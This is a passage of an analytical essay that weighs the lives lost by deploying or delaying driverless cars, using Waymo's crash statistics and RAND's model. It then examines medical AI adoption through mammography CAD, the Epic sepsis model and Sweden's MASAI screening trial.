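RAND's assumption that wide use speeds up learning matters more because it determines how long the wait is. Driverless cars improve largely by encountering new roads, weather and situations, and in 2017 developers had only small test fleets. If small fleets could have produced nearly perfect cars by 2025, waiting for them would have led to no extra deaths, partly because RAND assumes that people take up nearly perfect cars a decade faster than less safe ones. *The Enemy of Good*, RAND's full report on the policies, accepts that waiting could save about as many lives as early deployment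 if safety improved rapidly without wide use, but calls this implausible.

The case for introducing the cars early also assumes that they will keep improving. If they stayed 10% safer than human drivers for 50 years, waiting would save more than four times as many lives as introducing them early. The two policies would save the same number of lives if the early cars stayed 45% safer. The early cars seem unlikely to stop improving while test fleets continue to improve, unless owners can't update them.

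A backlash could also wipe out the advantage. In the rough calculation, if early crashes led the country to take driverless cars off the road until about 2035, introducing them in 2020 would save no more lives than waiting until 2040. Kalra warned that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" allowing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near-perfection.

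### What happened after 2020

Neither scenario happened. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, but the service grew slowly and nobody could buy a Level 4 car. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Americans together drive that far in about 43 minutes. In the rough calculation, driverless cars would already account for 13% of the country's driving. RAND's own curve may start more slowly, but Waymo is far behind any path that leads to 80% by 2060.

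Safety, by contrast, has improved faster than RAND assumed. If the cars went from 10% safer than human drivers in 2020 to 90% safer in 2035 at a steady rate, they would be about 45% safer by mid-2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

So the condition that RAND called implausible has partly come true. A tiny fleet was enough for a very large improvement, which suggests that keeping driverless cars scarce in the early 2020s caused fewer deaths than RAND's model implies. But Waymo improved while carrying passengers in a few cities and expanded from there, which is closer to Kalra's middle course than to waiting.

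The same progress makes further waiting more harmful. When a car is 10% safer than a human driver, a few years of testing might make it several times better. A car that is already 82% safer has little room to improve, and each year of delay gives up nearly the full benefit.

Groves cautioned at the time that he expected it to be "a very long time" before driverless cars could far outperform people in all conditions, but he thought they might offer huge benefits in some, according to Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). Waymo fits that description quite well. Its safety figures cover ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow, and they exclude freeways, where California has since barred its cars.

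### Waymo's crash record

The most useful outside check is the IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. The researchers started with the reports that companies must send to the federal regulator and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was off. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a driver would have reported. For example, they counted any crash with a deployed airbag, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

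That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, compared with about 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%. The judgement about reportable crashes adds uncertainty, but Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had overlooked two reportable crashes for every one they counted.

Waymo's own figures cover five times as many miles. Its percentages imply roughly these totals through June 2026:

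| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would still be at least 85%. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and doesn't count a case if it can't get the report in time. Even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 78%.

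IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although it studied an earlier period and used its own method. The two results aren't fully independent, because IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. But Waymo would have had to report three times its true mileage to show a 68% reduction when there was none, and there is no sign that it did.

Junctions account for the largest share of the injury crashes avoided, with Waymo's cars having 15 there instead of an expected 404. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and include cases in which a human driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can't always prevent by driving better.

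Differences between cities are harder to interpret. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but the two studies measured different kinds of crash in different years. Waymo reports similar rates for its own cars across cities, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The estimated human rate varies far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the variation in Waymo's advantage therefore comes from the human drivers, or from how well researchers count their crashes, so the average reduction is unlikely to apply exactly in a new city.

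### Making the comparison fair

Comparing a robotaxi's crashes with those of human drivers takes several adjustments, and each can change the answer.

People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The correction comes from national data and may not be accurate for every city. Waymo's results for airbag crashes and serious injuries don't use it.

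Where a car drives affects its crash rate, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites an analysis of driverless cars in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved to areas where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average. A robotaxi as safe as the drivers around it would look over 30% more dangerous than the county's average driver. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. Scanlon and his colleagues work for Waymo, but the company publishes the data that others need to check the adjustment.

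Waymo also leaves freeways out of the human figures because its own freeway mileage is still too small to compare. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo operates.

Researchers must also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

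Waymo's comparison with human drivers still leaves some differences unadjusted. It can't account for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It also includes drunk and reckless drivers, whom a robotaxi may not replace. And Waymo's cars often drive empty. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who points out that a taxi carries a driver and, about half the time, a passenger, while a robotaxi carries only the passenger. Since a robotaxi therefore has a third as many people on board on average, he would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if it drove no better.

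Waymo has a good answer to this. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty cars also can't explain why Waymo's vehicles injure so few pedestrians and cyclists.

These adjustments can't be made for other driverless car companies, because the federal order requires them to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Zoox, which Amazon owns. That would be about the same crash rate as human drivers in the IIHS study if Zoox's fleet had driven 2.5 million miles, but about a quarter of the human rate if it had driven ten million. Without the mileage, the count doesn't show whether Zoox's system is dangerous or very safe, and Waymo's record is no evidence about a competitor's car.

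### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo has not driven far enough to measure its death rate well. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), show how to calculate the distance required. If a car causes or suffers a death with probability F on each mile, the chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − F) to the power n. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, that chance has to fall to 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are. For any confidence level C, the required distance is

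n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues put the 2024 rate at 1.20, based on 39,345 deaths in 3.3 trillion miles, which lowers the required distance to about 250 million miles.

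Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but not without a death. Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), describes two fatal crashes. One was the San Francisco pile-up that a driver caused at about 98 miles an hour. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. Neither was the Waymo's fault, but both count, because human death rates also include crashes that someone else caused. Each death raises the distance Waymo needs:

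| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.20, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 650 million |

At the national rate, human drivers would have had 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had two, but a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have had two or fewer 37% of the time. Waymo's true rate could still be almost twice the human one. A third death came in August, after Waymo's latest mileage figures. Police in Dallas said a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

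Conclusions from so few deaths can reverse within months. In January 2026, when Waymo had driven 127 million miles, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman calculated for Zipper that its two deaths made its rate worse than the human average of about one per 80 million miles. By June, Waymo had driven enough additional miles without another death to bring its rate down to one per 136 million miles, better than the average, even though its cars had not become twice as safe.

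Raifman's comparison repeats the problem of comparing counts by vehicle with counts by crash. The national rate counts one death in a seven-car crash once, but if researchers kept a separate record for each car's maker, that death would appear in all seven. The national rate also includes rural roads and highways, which differ from Waymo's city streets in ways that could favour either Waymo or human drivers.

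Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer than ruling out that they are more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it was safer. By the same formula, a fleet with half as many deaths per mile would need about a billion. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will require about two billion miles. If Waymo drove five million miles a week, it would need more than six years to reach that total.

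By then, the cars will run different software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. He is right about the risk, but if every update erased the record, a car that keeps improving could never build up enough evidence about deaths. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on more common outcomes, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs only 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has already driven that far.

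### Washington's delay clock

Washington, D.C. is a test case for using such figures to estimate the harm from delay in one city. A 2020 city law required a safety study by late 2022. The city missed that deadline and still had no driverless service in March 2026. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, whose makers openly campaign for driverless cars, counts the deaths they believe the cars would have prevented since January 2023.

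The dashboard's first estimate starts with 52 road deaths in 2024 and is based on driverless cars preventing 85% of them, which would save 44 lives a year. For that to happen, every vehicle in the city, including trucks and motorcycles, would have to become as safe as a Waymo. The main estimate is based on driverless cars doing 10% of the driving, which would save about four lives a year. Attributing 44 deaths a year to the city's delay therefore overstates the dashboard's main estimate tenfold.

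Even the estimate of four lives depends heavily on the year. The dashboard lists 25 deaths for 2025, and the same calculation then yields two lives saved. The estimate depends less on the 85% figure, which comes from an early study of 7.1 million miles. A later study found 79% fewer injury crashes, and using that figure would lower the 2024 saving only from 4.4 lives to 4.1.

The inference from fewer injuries to fewer deaths is much weaker. Two of Waymo's three most serious crashes killed someone. For human drivers, the national death rate and Waymo's own estimates suggest that the share would be nearer one in 18. With only three crashes, the difference could be chance. But it is also consistent with a car that avoids most ordinary collisions and can do little about someone who hits it at 98 miles an hour. If so, deaths would fall by less than injuries. Waymo's own simulations of past fatal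 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, offer some evidence on the other side, though they are no substitute for a record on the road. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Ten per cent of the driving may also account for much less than 10% of the deaths. The dashboard lists drunk driving as a factor in 30% of the city's road deaths and speeding in 29%. Robotaxis would mostly replace ride-hail cars, which do about 7% of the driving in the centre of Washington. Ride-hail drivers are probably sober far more often than the people who cause fatal crashes. Robotaxis could save more lives than their mileage suggests if drinkers took them instead of driving, but would save fewer if they only replaced other taxis.

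Washington's roads differ too, as the dashboard's makers acknowledge. The city gets snow, which Waymo's data hardly include. The benefit also depends on how dangerous the local human drivers are, as the differences between Phoenix and San Francisco show.

The dashboard's clock also starts too early. In January 2023, Waymo had a public service only in Phoenix and San Francisco, and it didn't begin testing in Washington until April 2024. It took 12 months to go from testing to launch in Los Angeles and 15 in Austin, so it might have opened in Washington by July 2025. The city had 135 road deaths between the start of the clock and March 2026, and by the dashboard's method about 11 of them were preventable. Only 16 of the 135 came after July 2025. Even if robotaxis had taken 10% of the driving on their first day, the same method would count only one or two of those 16 as preventable.

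Most of the harm from delay comes later. If a service that would eventually do 10% of the city's driving starts a year late, it also reaches that level a year late, and Washington loses a year of the full benefit. That year would save two to four lives if deaths fell as much as injuries, or one or two if they fell by only 40%, roughly the difference between Waymo's two deaths and the 3.3 expected. The city would also lose a year's reduction in injuries, which is much better documented but which the dashboard doesn't count.

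### Whether demanding perfection costs lives

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people hold machines to a standard they would never apply to human drivers, and that others die as a result. His main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across a third of the city, and videos of Waymos stuck at junctions spread. The cars were stuck because requests for remote help came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymos got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without a crash or an injury. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and few of those deaths make the national news.

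He is right that the stalled cars were weak evidence about crash risk. His own reaction supports his point about perception. A month after publicly defending the technology, he sat in a Waymo that had stopped behind a construction dumpster and kept feeling that it was broken. But a car that blocks a junction can delay an ambulance, and that harm won't appear in Waymo's crash data. The power cut also showed that the fleet can overwhelm Waymo's remote staff, which could happen more often as the fleet grows.

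The essay's claim that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year describes a distant future. If they did all of the country's driving with 80% fewer deaths, they would save about 31,000 people a year. At the national death rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over all the miles Waymo has driven, so even a perfect Waymo could hardly have saved more lives than that. Waymo has probably prevented about 840 injury crashes so far, including 55 that would have killed or seriously injured someone.

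It is also unclear whether a demand for perfection is holding the cars back. New York's refusal has more to do with jobs, traffic and politics, and Washington missed a deadline for a study. Slotkin accepts that fear for jobs "isn't a misperception" and that safety data can't address it. He proposes requiring every company to publish its mileage, which would help whichever side is right.

Replying in part to an earlier article by Slotkin, the MIT transport researcher Zipper wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a trip with a human driver. Henry Liu, who leads a driverless car research centre at the University of Michigan, told him that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. This complaint was reasonable in January 2026, but the IIHS study in July largely resolved it, at least for Waymo on city streets. Zipper's conclusion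 still holds for deaths, freeways and every other company.

His doubts about remote staff matter more for Waymo's expansion than for its current safety record. The company's crash figures already reflect whatever help its cars receive, but they don't show how safe the cars would be if there were fewer people to help each one.

Zipper makes a stronger point about extra driving. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people but led to 30% more driving, crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If driverless cars reduce crashes per mile by a share r, total crashes stay the same when driving rises by r / (1 − r). A 25% rise in driving would therefore cancel the benefit of cars that are 20% safer, while at Waymo's 82% it would take a rise of more than 450%. Waymo's website gives the required rise as just over 80%, an arithmetic error that understates the company's case.

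Extra driving could still erode much of the gain. Injury crashes would increase if Waymos drove more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Empty trips use up part of that margin, as do trips by passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken the train. The objection is therefore decisive against a car only slightly safer than human drivers, like the one in RAND's early scenario, but probably not against Waymo.

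Finally, Zipper argues that governments have cheaper ways to save lives, such as speed limiters, traffic cameras and safer streets. Helsinki, which has no robotaxis, went a year without a road death. This argument is a good reason not to spend public money on driverless cars or delay other measures while waiting for them. It is a weaker reason to keep out a privately funded service, because a city can both lower its speed limits and license robotaxis.

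The disagreement is then about how much evidence a city should require before it allows the cars. Requiring proof about the death rate of a service like Waymo's before allowing it on ordinary streets leads to injuries that the service would have prevented. At current rates, every 100 million miles that Waymo drives in place of people prevents about 310 injury crashes, including about 20 that would have killed or seriously injured someone. If Waymo's death rate were the highest consistent with the data, the same miles would add about one death. A rate that high seems unlikely for a car with so few serious crashes, and Waymo can't gather the evidence to rule it out without driving more miles.

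## Medical AI: tools adopted before they worked and tools held back after they did

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, which gives them a fairer comparison than anyone has for robotaxis, but they have often done so late. American clinics spent years using software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and hospitals there adopted a sepsis alarm, before independent researchers found that neither worked well. AI for breast screening has since improved a great deal, and a Swedish trial has tested it on more than 50,000 women, but Norway and Britain are still running their own trials.

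### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected images. Those tests didn't show whether radiologists in ordinary clinics would find more cancers with it.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software seems to have spread more because of money than because of evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The next year Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

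Early results from ordinary clinics were already poor by then. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 clinics in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado started using CAD, and their rates changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.98 | 2.63 |
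| Cancers found that were still confined to the milk ducts | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), the clinics called back about 310 more women per 10,000 mammograms, did 29 more biopsies and found 0.5 more cancers. The increases in callbacks and biopsies were statistically significant, but the increase in cancers found was not. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, which may be too few to detect a real benefit. Across all 43 clinics, radiologists were less accurate overall with the software than without it, as the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also notes.

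The false alarms came from applying a sensitive detector to a rare disease. CAD put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every one on a cancer. Parasuraman and Riley had warned about such alarms a year before the software's approval.

These clinics were new to CAD and still used film, so Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

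The extra false alarms had therefore disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore the marks, in which case the software could hardly help them. It may even have done harm, since the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues warn against reading too much into this subgroup, and the study didn't randomly assign women to CAD. If CAD did do harm, one possible reason is complacency. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were more likely to miss a visible tumour if the software hadn't marked it.

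Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms cost more than $400 million a year. At that rate, Americans spent about $2.8 billion on it between 2008 and 2015 without any measured benefit. Its use kept growing after the first bad results, and by 2012 radiologists used it for 83% of the screening mammograms in a national research network.

CAD looked better in a British trial that used a different comparison. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women in which one radiologist with CAD found almost as many cancers as two without it. The American results make it doubtful that the software was responsible for this result, but a tool that adds little to one expert's work could still be useful if it frees a second expert for other patients.

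### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, although outsiders had hardly tested it.

When researchers at the University of Michigan did so, they found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

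Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model identified. Of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert, 183 involved patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each alert, finding one such patient takes about six hours. That could be a good use of time if it sometimes saves a life. But the same patient can trigger many alerts, staff who see mostly false ones may stop checking, and nobody knows how many of the 183 would have done better with earlier treatment. The hospitals that installed the model didn't have the figures to make this rough calculation.

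Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, which makes a model look accurate without making it useful.

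Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions at four American health systems over 227,091 hospital visits:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a patient with sepsis ranked above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

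The new version did better at every site, and typically flagged patients more than an hour before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The comparison leaves out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they began in the first hour before a blood count was available.

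The results look worse to a nurse responding to one alert at a time. A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores, and the usual method counts only the highest. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the new version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time by that method, but only 62% when they judged each score separately. At Wong and colleagues' sites, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce this burden by silencing repeat alerts for a few hours.

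In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, about as many as had moved to version 2. They kept using it after several outside tests had found it poor and its maker had produced something better. A hospital that dismissed version 2 because of version 1's record would be making the opposite mistake, if version 2 improves care. Better predictions don't prove that it does, because an accurate alert doesn't help a patient whom staff were about to treat anyway.

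### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was a harder test than American CAD had faced, because it compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one or the other.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but radiologists had to read each image before switching on the marks. That rule should make them less likely to look only at the marked areas.

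The figures on screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and those on later cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
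| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The last row gives the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and did. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI can cut the number of readings by almost half without making screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it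 prevents interval cancers.

The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Apart from chance, the other 65 would either have been found later or never have caused trouble. Early detection is a benefit for the first kind but leads to needless treatment for the second.

Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade growths in the milk ducts that doctors most worry about overtreating. Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. If all 65 were harmless and we left them out, the AI group's figure would still be 77%.

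The radiologists often overrode the software. They were told to call back women in the riskiest group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Calling back everyone in that group would have added about 400 callbacks, most of them probably false alarms.

The radiologists may also have come to trust the software more as the trial went on. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard screening found 5.1, according to Springer Medicine. The overall lead was 29%, so it must have been about 60% among the remaining 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and gained confidence when follow-up tests confirmed its warnings. The jump could also be due to chance, since the last group included only about 150 cancers.

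The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one program and 16 radiologists who knew which women were in which group. It was also far too small to measure deaths from breast cancer.

Other studies found smaller gains. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4%, and a Korean study in which giving AI to a single radiologist raised it by 14%. The review advises against averaging these results because the studies tested different ways of using AI. How a clinic uses AI may matter as much as which program it buys.

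### How quickly screening programmes have acted

Some Swedish regions adopted AI for breast screening before there was enough evidence that it worked. Värmland has used it since 2022 to let one radiologist instead of two read low-risk mammograms, mainly because of a shortage of radiologists, according to *Region Värmland*, a page by Sectra, which supplied the system. The decision looks much less like premature trust if the alternative was a backlog rather than a reading by two rested specialists.

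Region Skåne (2024), where MASAI took place, concluded that one radiologist using AI was at least as good as two radiologists at finding suspected cancer. It rated the evidence as moderately reliable and noted that no study had measured deaths or quality of life. Sjödin (2025) listed at least six of Sweden's 21 regions as planning to introduce AI, and Lund University said after the final results that many had started doing so.

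Kristina Lång, who led the trial, thinks clinics can start using the software fairly easily, since they mainly have to connect it to their existing systems. Magnus Boman of Karolinska Institutet (2026) is less optimistic about medical AI in general and says that going from a successful pilot to everyday use takes many years. AI Sweden's *Responsible use of AI in breast cancer screening* adds that regions differ in money and expertise, and calls for national guidance.

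Norway is testing Transpara in its own trial (*AIMS Norway*, Norwegian Institute of Public Health). The UK government has put £11 million into a trial called EDITH, which compares double reading with two ways of using AI (*World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*). EDITH received ethics approval only in November 2025 (*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, ISRCTN registry).

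### What a year of waiting costs

Norway makes a useful example because it publishes the number of women it invites to screening, which was 328,000 in 2025 according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (2026). Suppose that three-quarters of them attend, that AI would make the same difference as in MASAI, and that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and her colleagues assumed. A year without AI then costs roughly this much:

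| | Best estimate | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers not found at that screening | 350 | About 50 if AI raises detection by only 4% |
| Additional interval cancers | 50 | From 170 more to 70 fewer |
| Additional readings by radiologists | 226,000 | Depends on how many mammograms need two readers |
| Additional hours of reading | 4,500 | Nobody measured the time saved in MASAI |

The range for interval cancers comes from the trial's confidence interval, which The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives as a difference per 1,000 women.

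The 350 is the most striking number in the table and the easiest to misuse, because most of those women would learn of their cancer later, often at the next screening, and some have cancers that would never harm them. The 50 interval cancers are a better measure of harm from delay, but the true number could be zero. The 4,500 hours are the most certain saving, equal to the working time of fewer than three full-time radiologists. That helps a country short of breast specialists but wouldn't end the shortage.

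Norwegian doctors have reason to want their own trial, because the two countries differ in which women they screen, how often, and how many they call back, according to Tidsskriftet's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025). A trial also gives up much less of the benefit than refusing AI altogether. If every woman takes part and half get AI, a two-year trial gives up one year's benefit, which is about 50 fewer interval cancers on the best estimate. In return, Norway learns whether adopting AI would be a mistake, which could last for a decade.

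Waiting for better software is a weaker reason for delay. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version already exists. In a study of Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). But both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers, the ones radiologists most need help with. A programme that insists on evidence about the latest version will never have it, and in this case waiting would have gained little.

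I think it was reasonable for countries to hold back until January 2026, because until then nobody knew whether finding additional cancers with AI meant fewer interval cancers or only more treatment. Since then, programmes like Sweden's have had little reason to have two radiologists read every low-risk mammogram. Elsewhere, it is sensible to start a large trial promptly. Neither Norway nor the UK has rejected AI because of outdated evidence, so "premature distrust" would describe either unfairly, but patients can lose as much from slow testing as from a refusal.

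### Whether the old software's failure slowed the new

There is little direct evidence that bad experiences with CAD made radiologists distrust its successor in mammography. Such distrust would make sense in radiologists who had spent years dismissing useless CAD marks, and research on trust suggests that people carry a bad impression from one system to another. But American clinics kept using CAD long after the disappointing studies, which suggests that they had not lost faith in it.

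A sceptic who remembered CAD would also have been partly right, because CAD had done well on selected images and then failed in clinics. Modern AI had likewise done well on past mammograms. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, for instance, describes a test on 115,973 scans from British women screened in 2015 and 2016. Such tests can't show how radiologists will behave when they see the AI's results. CAD's failure gave researchers good reason to demand a randomised trial, and one was carried out in Sweden.

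CAD's failure doesn't justify ignoring the MASAI trial's results, because the two technologies work differently. CAD marked most mammograms, which added to American radiologists' work because they had to review the marks and dismiss nearly all of them. Transpara, which was trained on large numbers of images, gives each mammogram a single score. In MASAI, those scores selected about 7% of women for a second reader, which spared Swedish radiologists a second reading for the rest. A radiologist who says "we tried computers and they didn't help" is treating the two as one technology, as people do when they confuse Autopilot with a robotaxi.

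Payment may explain these adoption decisions better than trust does. Medicare paid American clinics extra for each mammogram they read with CAD, whether or not it helped. A Norwegian or British programme has a fixed budget and gains from AI only if it saves staff time or finds cancers earlier. Those incentives alone would lead American clinics to adopt ineffective tools quickly and European programmes to delay adopting effective ones.

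### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

A hospital can choose the right tool and still gain little if its doctors use the tool's advice badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

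The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated those predictions as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. Kong and colleagues later built this double-counting into their model. In contrast, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these habits, assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist is usually better than having them work on it together. MASAI partly divided the work this way, because the AI determined how many people read each mammogram. But a radiologist read every mammogram with the AI's marks available to help, so MASAI's good results also show that working together can succeed when the procedure is well designed.

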